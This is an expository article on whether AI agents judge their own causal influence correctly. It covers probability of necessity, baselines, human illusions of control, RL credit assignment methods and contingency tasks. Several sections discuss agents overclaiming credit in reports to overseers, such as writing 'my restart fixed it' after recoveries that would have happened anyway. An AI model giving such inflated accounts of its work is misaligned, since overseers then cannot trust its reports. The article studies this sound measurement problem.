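# Calibration of AI agents about their own causal influence on outcomes

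## What it means for an agent to judge its own influence correctly

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions and sees their results. When an agent acts and something good follows, it may state or assume that its action was the cause. Such a statement or assumption is a self-attribution. Calibration about causal influence is the match between an agent's self-attributions and the difference its actions made. It matters to the overseer, the person or system that relies on the agent's report to decide what to accept, correct or stop. It also affects what the agent does next, because an agent that credits a useless step will probably repeat it. Statisticians and lawyers studied how to tell whether one event caused another long before there were AI agents, and psychologists have spent fifty years studying how people judge their own influence.

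### A restart and a recovery

Suppose an agent looks after a web service that sometimes goes down. The service comes back within ten minutes in 60% of incidents when the agent leaves it alone, and in 72% when the agent restarts it. Restarting therefore raises the chance of recovery within ten minutes by 12 percentage points. This increase is the restart's causal influence, which is the difference an action makes to the chance or size of an outcome compared with a stated alternative, called the baseline. Here, the baseline is leaving the service alone.

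Now suppose the agent does restart the service in 100 incidents, and the service recovers in 72 of them. If a restart never does harm, and the incidents are otherwise alike, about 60 of those recoveries would have happened anyway, and the restart made the difference in the other 12. An agent that writes "my restart fixed it" after every recovery is therefore wrong five times in six, even though restarting is a good habit.

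The one in six is the "probability of necessity", which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both did occur. They show that it equals 1 − 1/RR under two assumptions, where RR, the risk ratio, is the outcome's rate with the action divided by its rate without it. Here RR is 0.72/0.60 = 1.2, and 1 − 1/1.2 is one sixth. The assumptions are that nothing that leads the agent to restart also affects recovery in another way (no confounding), and that a restart never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it.

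The no-harm assumption is easy to doubt, since a restart can interrupt a repair that was already under way. Drop it, and the same two percentages fix only a range. The probability of necessity can then lie anywhere from 0.12/0.72, still one in six, up to 0.40/0.72, or 56%. The two ends of the range look like this:

| Out of 100 incidents, the service would recover | If restarts never harm | If restarts harm as often as the figures allow |
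|---|---|---|
| with or without a restart | 60 | 32 |
| only with a restart | 12 | 40 |
| only without a restart | 0 | 28 |
| in neither case | 28 | 0 |

Both columns give 72 recoveries with a restart and 60 without, so counting more recoveries will never distinguish them. In the left column, the agent caused none of the 28 failures that followed a restart, while in the right column it caused all of them. An agent could therefore know its average influence precisely without knowing which outages it prolonged.

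### The average effect and the single case

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates the question of whether something can cause an outcome in general from the question of whether it did so in a particular case, and illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court did not accept the general claim for doses up to 40 mg, but was willing to consider it for 80 mg. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim, and Pfizer won. For an agent, "restarts raise the recovery rate by 12 points" is a general claim, while "my restart ended Tuesday's outage" is a claim about one case.

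Nobody can check the claim about Tuesday directly. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains why in terms of potential outcomes: each incident has one outcome that would follow a restart and another that would follow leaving things alone, and we can only ever observe one of them. This limit is logical, so more data about Tuesday will not remove it. The usual solution, which *The Big Three* (2020) takes from the statistician Paul Holland, is to estimate the average effect over many comparable cases instead of the effect in a single case.

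Courts have often used average effects to judge individual cases by asking whether the risk ratio exceeds 2. If it does, and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity must exceed one half, so the action more probably than not made the difference. The restart's ratio of 1.2 is well below 2. But as Dawid and Musio point out, a ratio below 2 does not prove that the action probably made no difference. The restart's probability of necessity could still be as high as 56%.

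Confounding can distort an agent's judgment more than either of these. Tian and Pearl give a deliberately contrived example in which a drug kills 16 patients per 1,000 in a randomized trial, against 14 per 1,000 without it. Based on the trial alone, the chance that the drug was to blame when a patient who took it died would be estimated at 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The 28 deaths among non-users are 1.4% of all 2,000 people, which is the death rate expected from the trial if nobody took the drug. The non-users therefore account for every death that would have happened without it. The two users who died would have lived, so the correct figure is 100%. Agents also choose their actions, so their records can be confounded in the same way. If an agent restarts services only when the logs look a certain way, its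 record mixes the effect of restarting with the effect of its own selection.

### Influence compared with what?

The figure of 12 points belongs to restarting as against doing nothing. *The Big Three* puts the general rule compactly: one defines a cause in relation to another cause. Suppose the agent also had some other options, with these invented recovery rates:

| Baseline | Recovery under the baseline | Influence of a restart |
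|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | +12 points |
| Clear the cache, which is quicker | 70% | +2 points |
| Act as the agent usually does (restart nine times in ten, otherwise wait) | 70.8% | +1.2 points |
| Undo the latest software update | 80% | −8 points |

All four rows are correct. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the comparison with usual behaviour is called the advantage. The last row is awkward for an agent to report because the restart was better than doing nothing but still the wrong move.

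The outcome must also be defined carefully. If "recovery" means that the service is up by the next morning, nearly every incident may end in recovery whatever the agent does, and the restart then has almost no influence. Dawid and Musio consider similar choices for one of their patients, Juanita, who took 80 mg of Lipitor a day for three years. They ask whether she developed diabetes because she took 80 mg rather than 40, or because she took it for three years rather than two. Each question requires comparing what happened with a different hypothetical case.

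Even when the action and the outcome are specified, someone has to decide what else stays the same in the imagined world. When American states sued tobacco companies for the health costs of concealing the dangers of smoking, their claim made sense only if lifetimes were held fixed. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and their care might have cost more. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science". The same problem arises in a long agent run. If we imagine the run without a bug fix the agent made in step 12 and keep the remaining steps as they were, the fix may have been essential. But if we assume the agent would have noticed the bug in step 20 and fixed it then, the earlier fix saved eight steps. There may be no fact that settles which assumption is right, which is a good reason to state the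 baseline in any claim about influence.

### Four claims in one sentence

The report "I restarted the service and resolved the outage" contains at least three claims, and a reader may well infer a fourth.

| Claim | In the restart case | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeded | The service is up and answering requests | Check the service, with a test the agent did not write |
| I did this work | The agent issued the restart and it completed | Compare the report with the log of actions |
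| My work caused the success | Without the restart the service would have stayed down | Withhold the restart in a random share of similar incidents, or run the incident again without it |
| Nothing cheaper would have done | Waiting longer or clearing the cache would have failed | Try the named alternatives on similar incidents |

An overseer can use the record to check whether the outcome was a success and whether the agent took the action it reports. Checking whether the action caused the success requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which the record does not contain. The causal claim can be false even when the other two are true, as it is for 60 of the 72 recoveries in the worked case. It is harder still to check whether a smaller intervention would have been enough. For example, a restart may have ended an outage that reloading one configuration file would also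 have ended. The possible alternatives are endless, so a tester can score this claim only against those somebody has written down. Overclaiming means reporting work or success that the agent's own record does not support, so an audit can catch every instance of it and still pass an agent whose causal claims are mostly wrong.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies influence in the other direction, from a user's suggestion to a language model's answer, but its scoring method can be adapted to an agent's causal claims. It counts the model's account as faithful if the model cites the suggestion when, and only when, the answer depended on it. The paper's reason is that a user can already see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion, so the model's statement adds something only if it tells them about dependence. Similarly, an overseer can already see that the service came back after the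 restart, so the agent's claim is informative only if it tells them whether the restart caused the recovery.

The paper scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on cases where the influence was real and the success rate on cases where it was not. This measure suits restarts too. An agent that always claims credit is right about all 12 real rescues and wrong about all 60 others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the level of chance. An agent that never claims credit also gets 0.50, although it would be right 83% of the time on a plain count. In *Did the Model Use That?*, a model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer, which is the part most overseers read.

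### A calibrated record over 100 incidents

Calibration means that stated values agree with measured ones, so things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the example of the 100 restarts, with no harm and no confounding, an agent that knows only the overall rates should assign a probability of about 17% to "my restart made the difference" after each of the 72 recoveries. Those probabilities add up to about 12 rescues, which matches the comparison with unaided incidents. An agent that says 90% each time is claiming about 65 rescues, or 53 too many.

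The overseer can test the total without knowing whether the restart caused the recovery in any particular incident, by leaving the service alone in some randomly chosen incidents and comparing recovery rates. If the service is restarted in 100 incidents and left alone in another 100, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is precise enough to refute a claim of 65 rescues, but not to show that restarts help at all. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take roughly a thousand incidents of each kind, so verifying fine calibration takes far more incidents than detecting gross overconfidence.

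A record can also be calibrated but nearly useless. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 incidents the server process has frozen, and that 2 of these would recover unaided but 14 recover with a restart. In the other 80, the same 58 recover either way, so the totals are still 60 without a restart and 72 with one. An agent that can recognise a frozen process should claim 86% (12 in 14) for each of the 14 recoveries from a freeze and zero for the other 58. The flat 17% record is also calibrated, but an overseer cannot use it to see which restarts were worth making. Dawid and Musio similarly note that in legal cases, information about a person's other characteristics can narrow the range for the probability of causation.

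The record also needs entries for the 28 failures, because an agent that assesses its influence only after good outcomes can miss cases where it made things worse.

### Errors in both directions

Mistaking luck for one's own work is the error that gets the attention, but an agent can just as well miss harm it caused or fail to notice that its action was working. For example, restarts help but still fail in 28% of incidents, so an agent that takes two early failures as proof that restarts are useless will stop using a good tool.

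People seem both to overestimate and to underestimate their own influence. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes experiments by Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. Participants tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. They were accurate only when it worked 100% of the time. These results need some caution because other papers by Gino have drawn accusations of data fabrication, which Gino denies, and Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators account for their shared data, that Gino handled all the data files for this study. Moore also reports there that a direct replication of one of the experiments largely matched the original.

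If the pattern holds, it affects how agents should be tested. When an agent's true influence is zero, any error in estimating its size must be an overestimate, so a test made up only of actions that have no effect will make an agent that is merely imprecise look overconfident.

### Two human tendencies

Much of the vocabulary for these errors comes from psychology. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting personal success with a probability "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best-known experiment, in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average to sell it back, compared with $1.96 for those who had no choice. In another of Langer's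 experiments, participants could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Among those who saw their numbers over several days, which kept them involved, 64% kept the old ticket, twice the share among those who saw all the numbers at once.

Later experiments have cast doubt on Langer's claim that choosing makes people feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely had this effect. They note that Langer's workers may just have liked their tickets or feared they would regret selling a winner. When choosers did rate their option higher, they had already believed in it before they chose. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and three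 boxes, one of which held a prize at random. About 22% gave the boxes unequal odds, whether they had picked a box or been given one. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little, but they doubt this refutes Langer's idea, since people who play their family's birthdays also believe in the numbers before choosing them.

Another explanation of the illusion of control looks better supported and is more relevant to machines. In the experiments of *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants often reported control over events they did not influence, but only when their actions and the events happened to coincide. Simulations showed that sensitivity to such chance correlations is enough to produce the illusion, without an inflated view of oneself. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* likewise presents the illusion as a special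 case of a general illusion of causality, which also arises in people who merely hear that somebody took a fake medicine and felt better. An agent could therefore have this fault without anything like an ego. One way to test for it would be to show the agent another agent's restarts and see whether it overrates their effect too.

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to take responsibility for good outcomes and blame bad ones on circumstances. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, mention drivers who blame accidents on the weather and credit near misses to their own skill. The effect is large. Coalson cites a 2004 meta-analysis of 266 studies by Mezulis and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations. Shepperd and colleagues think the bias has several causes at once. People protect their self-worth and manage how they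 look to others. They also plan for success, so only failure needs further explanation, and they tend to look for that outside themselves first. People who expect to do badly show less of the bias, and sometimes the reverse.

The research on people supplies hypotheses about AI systems, not evidence about them, and the hypotheses depend on the proposed cause. If the bias comes from managing impressions, an agent's claims should shift with its audience. They should instead follow the agent's own forecast of success if the bias comes from expectations. A language model might also pick up the wording of human credit-taking from its training text without any of these causes, or training might push it towards false modesty. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) takes its question from the human research and tests models directly. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance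 Perceptions of Control* points out that showing someone's sense of control is illusory requires knowing how much control they really have, which is almost never known outside the laboratory. Researchers who test software agents have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can often set the amount of control in advance or run the task again without the agent's action.

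## How reinforcement learning separates an action's effect from chance

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm raises the probability of the actions that seem to have produced it. The algorithm therefore has to estimate how much of a good result came from the action and how much would have happened anyway, which the restarting agent misjudged. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, a term that dates to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In problems small enough to calculate exactly, their methods give the true value of an action's influence, so one can compare an agent's claim with it.

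### An equation for skill and luck

The agent's state at each step is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return, G, is the total reward of a run. The value V(s) is the average return from state s onwards when the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the comparison with usual behaviour from the table of baselines.

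Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who play the lottery with their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the difference between their outcomes is luck. To extend this to longer runs, Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player, called nature, which picks the next state after the agent picks an action. Each of nature's moves also has an advantage, B. If the new state is s′, B is V(s′) minus the average value of all the states that could have followed.

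The decomposition takes only a few lines. At each step, take the reward r, add the value of the new state and subtract the value of the old one. The result, r + V(s′) − V(s), is how much better the step went than expected. It splits exactly into the part due to the action, A, and the part due to nature, B. Now add up all the steps of a run. The rewards sum to G. Among the values, every state in the middle of the run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the starting state s₀ remains:

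G = V(s₀) + ΣA + ΣB

In words, the return equals the expected return plus skill plus luck. If later rewards count for less, each term includes a discount factor, but the equation has the same form. It holds for every run, not just on average.

V, A and B are not known in advance, so Pan and Schölkopf fit all three to recorded runs by least squares. They constrain the agent's advantages to average to zero over its policy, and nature's to average to zero over the probabilities of each next state. Those probabilities are usually unknown, so they train a neural network to approximate them. The estimate of luck is therefore only as good as the network's approximation.

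### A success with the worse tool

Suppose tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 60%, and the agent picks each half the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so the expected return is 0.75. Picking A has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15, and picking B has an advantage of −0.15.

| Tool and result | Share of runs | Expected return | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45% | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 1 |
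| A fails | 5% | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.90 | 0 |
| B succeeds | 30% | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.40 | 1 |
| B fails | 20% | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent succeeded even though its choice lowered the chance of success. Such runs make up 30 of every 75 successes, so an agent that takes success as proof that it chose a good tool will be wrong 40% of the time.

Once the agent learns to pick A every time, its expected return rises to 0.90 and the advantage of picking A falls to exactly zero, because A is now its usual behaviour. Under the equation, every difference between its runs is then luck. The agent is still competent, but its competence is now counted in the first term, V(s₀), which isn't labelled "skill". Under any policy, the advantages of the agent's own choices average to zero in each state. The agent's own average behaviour is a good baseline for an algorithm that wants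 to improve the policy. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent is worth running needs a different baseline, such as an agent that always picks B, against which picking A is worth +0.30.

### Subtracting luck that shows up later

The simplest training algorithms only estimate advantages. After a run, they adjust the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it minus a baseline such as V(s). Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this *post hoc ergo propter hoc* reasoning ("after it, therefore because of it"). The adjustments are right on average, but those from any single run can be badly misleading.

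In their example, a girl called Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays poorly, but her partner Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Alice did not know how good Megan was, so before the game she could expect a result of about 0, and the win gives all her actions, including her mistakes, a credit of about +1. By the end of the game, Megan's skill is clear. If the baseline takes that skill into account, the expected result rises to nearly +1 and the credit for Alice's actions falls to near zero.

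The correction is valid only if the hindsight information does not depend on the action being credited. If Megan scored because Alice passed well, then subtracting Megan's goals also subtracts Alice's contribution. Mesnard and colleagues enforce this condition with two competing networks. One summarises the rest of the run to predict the return. The other predicts the agent's action from that summary, and training penalises the first network when its summary makes the action easier to predict. They prove that when the condition holds, the corrected credit is still right on average and varies no more than the uncorrected credit.

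The correction can make learning much faster. In one of their tasks, the agent must pick up a key, which earns nothing at the time, then collect apples, and finally open a door for a reward of 1. When the value of an apple was randomly set to 1 or 10 for each run, the variation in apple rewards obscured the reward for the door, and a standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. The corrected version learned quickly. When every apple was worth 1, both versions solved the task.

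Correcting for luck can also remove credit that an action deserves. In a simpler test with very little noise, some information about the agent's action leaked into the summary, and the algorithm treated results caused entirely by the agent as luck. With enough leakage, every action's credit falls to zero and the agent learns nothing, which Mesnard and colleagues liken to learned helplessness.

### Rerunning an episode with other actions

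Even with perfect values, an advantage averages over many possible futures, so it does not show whether an action changed the outcome of a particular run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, try to assign credit within a single run by simulating it again with some actions changed.

Take a run with T actions and outcome Y. Choose a set Z of those actions and replace each one with a draw from a baseline policy. As long as the rerun passes through the same states and actions as the original, chance events stay as they were, and once it leaves that path the simulator draws new ones. Call the new outcome Y_Z, and let f(Z) = Y − Y_Z. The credit of action t is then

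φₜ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

where the sum runs over every set Z that leaves out action t, and |Z| is the number of actions in Z. The factorials only count orderings. One replaces the actions one after another in a random order, notes how far the outcome drops when action t's turn comes, and averages over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its members.

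The paper's main test, SkillLuck, shows how this works. The first action picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip determines it and no later action matters. In a two-step version, suppose the agent acts at random and the baseline is the same random behaviour. The agent happens to choose the skill branch, then the right last action, and wins. Replacing only the first action with the baseline lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.75, a drop of 0.25. If the last action has already been replaced, the average outcome is 0.5, and replacing the first action too doesn't change it. The first action's credit is the average of 0.25 and 0, or 0.125. The last action's credit, calculated the same way, is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, which is the difference between this win and the baseline average.

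Li and colleagues want credit to meet four criteria:

- *Causal admissibility*: an action that is not a cause gets no credit.
- *Causal power*: an action that is a cause gets some.
- *Causal normality*: of two actions with equal effects, the one that departs more from the baseline's usual behaviour gets more.
- *Causal effect scaling*: against the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit.

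They argue that their formula meets all four. The second is doubtful, because positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel. Suppose two actions earn a reward if they match. The agent always plays 1 and the baseline always plays 0, so both earn the reward. Changing just one of the agent's actions would have lost the reward, but the formula gives each action zero.

None of the rival methods handled SkillLuck correctly. An ideal method gives the last action on the luck branch no credit, and gives the first action more credit in a skilled win than on the luck branch. The advantage meets only the first requirement, because both branches give an average reward of 0.5 while the agent acts at random. Methods that discount by time give more credit to whichever action came last before the reward. Other methods train a network to predict the return from the steps of a run, which mixes the agent's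 influence with the environment's. Hindsight credit assignment, which compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the final state, fails because both branches end in the same final observation.

In training runs of 100 steps, several older methods did as well as the new one or better when rewards had no noise. When the noise was three times the size of the reward, the new method beat all of them. The researchers who proposed the method also chose the criteria and built the task to show the problem, and all their training tasks are small. The results are therefore good evidence that separating an action's effect from chance matters, but weaker evidence about large agents. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, as do [the replays of recorded runs that researchers use to find a decisive step](#).

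The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for restarts. In a grid puzzle, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline is random movement, almost every step gets similar credit, because one wrong step would have spoiled the run. Li and colleagues then used a baseline that already walks towards the goal but ignores keys and walls. The steps after the door got almost no credit, and the credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that this baseline would not have made.

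### Two correct answers for one success

For the two tools, this rule gives a single outcome a credit that differs from the advantage. Suppose the agent picked B and succeeded. Half of the replacement draws are B again and keep the recorded success. The other half are A, which succeeds 90% of the time. The average outcome across the draws is 0.95, so the choice of B gets a credit of 1 − 0.95 = +0.05. After a failure with B, the credit is 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. The average of these two credits, weighted by how often B succeeds and fails, is −0.15, which equals the advantage.

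So the same success can earn −0.15 or +0.05. The first number is based on what the agent could expect when it made the choice. The second compares what actually happened, luck included, with what another choice would have brought. Using the second number to judge the decision would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Luck also affects credit in the two-step version of SkillLuck, where choosing the luck branch earns +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss. A skilled win earns its first action more credit only on average.

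The figure of +0.05 also assumes that chance affects the two tools independently, which no record of runs can test. If the tools fail on the same hard cases, so that A works whenever B does, B's success deserves no credit. If their failures overlap as little as the success rates allow, B's success deserves about +0.08. The average of −0.15 is the same in every case. The same problem arose with restarts, where the recovery rates determined the average effect but not how many outages a restart had prolonged. Li and colleagues assume independence because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and they list correlated noise as a case their method does not cover.

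### One score for every word

Language models usually learn from much coarser credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and receives a reward for each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and assigns that value as the advantage of every token (a word or part of a word) in the attempt.

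Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the successful attempt gets +1.73 and every token of the other three gets −0.58. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If the model wasted ten steps and chose the worse tool before getting lucky, the tokens in those steps also get +1.73. According to *ProCAP* (2026), this kind of credit rewards harmful turns in successful runs and penalises useful turns in failed ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end, the method compares attempts with each other but cannot distinguish between the steps of one attempt.

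Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the algorithm reinforces rarer successes more strongly. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes the method in terms of q, the fraction of attempts that succeed, and shows that a success scores √((1 − q)/q). That is +1 when half the attempts succeed, +1.73 when one in four does and +2.65 when one in eight does. The stronger reinforcement is sensible if the model has found a rare solution, but wrong if the success was a fluke.

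*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes assigning credit to whole attempts as the limitation that most newer methods address. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a single token as the change in the expected chance of success when the model writes it. This is an advantage in the sense used above, and it is hard to estimate for every token of a long run.

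### Does luck average out?

Defenders of coarse credit reasonably reply that the algorithm never relies on one run. A bad choice sometimes succeeds by luck, but over thousands of attempts it succeeds less often than the alternative, so the updates add up in the right direction. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, proves this for the simplest version of the method. When each attempt's reward is compared with the average of the others, random faults in the environment leave the expected update correct. Including the attempt itself in the average only shrinks the update, to three quarters of its size in a group of four.

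In groups of four, without dividing by the standard deviation, an attempt that picks tool B gets an average credit of −0.11, which is three quarters of −0.15 and has the correct sign. But the credit of a single attempt varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.41, so it takes roughly 54 attempts with B, from separate groups, before the average lies two standard errors below zero. That is a small number for one choice between two tools, but in a run of a hundred steps, each step's credit also includes the noise from the other ninety-nine.

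To measure how large the noise can be, Sakib trained a small language model of two billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of the eligible tool calls ran into a fault. Sakib ran each of 16 tasks under eight fixed fault schedules, with eight attempts per schedule, to separate the schedule's effect from everything else. The schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after. Because Sakib chose the faults to make luck matter, these shares do not carry over to other settings. The rest of the variance is not pure skill either, because whether a fault ruins an attempt depends partly on how the agent responds to it.

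Grading mistakes also add luck to the rewards. When the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct results, 56% of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct still showed a difference in reward. If the grader fails one of the eight, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47, although it was as good as the others. To reduce the role of luck, Sakib exposed all attempts in a group to the same faults. Under tool faults, this raised final success from 61.8% to 66.8% on average. But the experiment missed its main preregistered learning target, and it showed no clear gain in learning under grading mistakes.

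The theorem does not cover the usual version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. More importantly, it does not cover training methods that discard failed attempts, because its averages are right only if the attempts in which B failed lower B's credit.

### When only successes stay in the data

Suppose a developer runs the two-tool agent 100 times, keeps only the successes and trains the model to imitate them. The kept set contains 45 runs with A and 30 with B, so the new model picks B 40% of the time and succeeds in 78% of its runs. That is up from 75%, but well short of the 90% it would reach by always picking A, and collecting a million runs instead of 100 would not change it. Repeating the procedure helps because each round multiplies the odds of picking A by 1.5. A more serious problem for calibration is that the kept data contains no failures, so a model trained on it to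 predict the result of picking B would predict that B always works.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analysed this error in a then-popular family of agents, of which Decision Transformer is the best known. Developers trained these agents to predict the next action from the current state and the return that eventually followed. To use an agent, they gave it a high return as input and let it act. The agent then did whatever usually came before high returns in its training data.

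In Paster and colleagues' example, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles. The data contains all three equally often. A third of the runs that paid exactly 1 came from a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. No amount of data fixes this, because selecting the runs that paid 1 excludes every run in which that gamble lost.

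One remedy is to group runs by what the agent did, making sure that a run's group gives no information about how chance turned out, and then to label each run with its group's average return. With this method, the average return rose from −0.02 to 1.0 on a gambling task, from 0.57 to 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048, and from 0.80 to 0.99 on the board game Connect Four. The best possible return in each case is 1.0.

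*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. One action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1%, and another always gives 10. An agent asked for the highest return in its data picks the first, which is worth 1 on average. Repeated rounds of selection would not help, because the best results always come from the first action. Yang and colleagues instead condition the agent on a summary of the future that is trained to contain no information about random rewards or transitions. They object that Paster and colleagues' averages can group together two very different behaviours that earn the same return.

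These papers come from a debate of a few years ago, but the problem they describe remains. Li and colleagues still included Decision Transformer in their 2026 comparison and found that it met none of their four criteria. Developers who train a language model only on its own successful runs make the same kind of selection, whatever its architecture.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

An agent can also misjudge its influence before any result arrives. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how this happens to a model trained to predict experts' behaviour. If one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box gets opened contains the prize.

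Now the model acts on its own, with no information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, in line with its training. It then treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, just as it would treat the expert's, and predicts with certainty that it will win, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The mistake is confounding of the kind that distorted the drug example earlier. In the recordings, the location of the prize caused both the choice and the result. When the model chooses, that link is gone. The right calculation treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves beliefs about everything that came before the action unchanged:

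| | Chance that the prize is in the opened box |
|---|---|
| An expert who knows the location opens it | 1 |
| The model opens it, and wrongly treats this as evidence | 1 |
| The model opens it, and treats this as an intervention | 1/2 |

The model can still learn from what it finds inside. Ortega and colleagues write that one cannot learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects". They extend the criticism to agents that condition their actions on a desired return, because choosing that return is itself an action, and the model wrongly treats it as evidence about the world.

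A maintenance agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from the logs of engineers who restarted a service only when they could see that its process had frozen. If the agent restarts a service on a guess, it may treat its own restart as evidence that the process had frozen, and so overestimate the chance that the restart will work.

The delusion disappears when the model sees everything the expert saw, and it shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the missing facts. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions, if the error signal for those actions comes from what the expert would have done in the model's place. Reinforcement learning on the model's own runs should also help, because it tests the model's guesses against their real consequences. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the delusion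 remains in today's language models.

### From correct credit to correct statements

Even if training gave every action exactly the right credit, it would teach the two-tool agent to pick A but not to say how much picking A contributed. The algorithm uses each advantage to adjust the model's weights and then discards it, so the number never appears in the model's input.

After a service comes back up, an agent may write "my restart fixed it". If the grader only checks whether the service is up, that sentence cannot change the reward. In a successful run, it receives positive credit like every other token, but "it may have recovered on its own" would have received the same credit, so the training updates cancel out over many runs. Rewarding outcomes therefore doesn't consistently make the model more or less accurate about causes. That changes if the grader reads the report, since the model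 then learns whatever wording gets a better grade, or if [training rewards reflections that improve the next attempt](#).

We can therefore find out what a trained model believes about its luck only by testing what it says and does. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) did this with two tools whose reliability was recorded. It found that after a single chance failure of the better tool, some models wrote lessons that steered later runs towards the worse one.

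## Experiments in which models judge causes from lists of trials

Psychologists usually study causal judgement with the contingency judgement task. A participant sees a series of cases, each showing whether a possible cause was present and whether an outcome followed, and then rates how strongly the cause produced the outcome. The task is easy to run on a language model because the cases fit in a prompt and the experimenter knows the right answer.

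### Four counts and a subtraction

Suppose an agent acts in 80 of 100 incidents and stays out of the other 20, with these results:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 60 (a) | 20 (b) | 75% |
| Agent stayed out | 15 (c) | 5 (d) | 75% |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the outcome's frequency when the agent acts minus its frequency when the agent does not:

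ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 60/80 − 15/20 = 0

If the agent's choice of incidents had nothing to do with their difficulty, its action made no difference on average. The agent still saw 60 successes follow its action and could truthfully report that 80% of all recoveries came after it acted, but that figure only reflects how often it acted. People make this mistake too. In *Illusions of causality*, a review of twenty years of their own experiments, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) note that people give special weight to cell a, where the cause and the outcome coincide.

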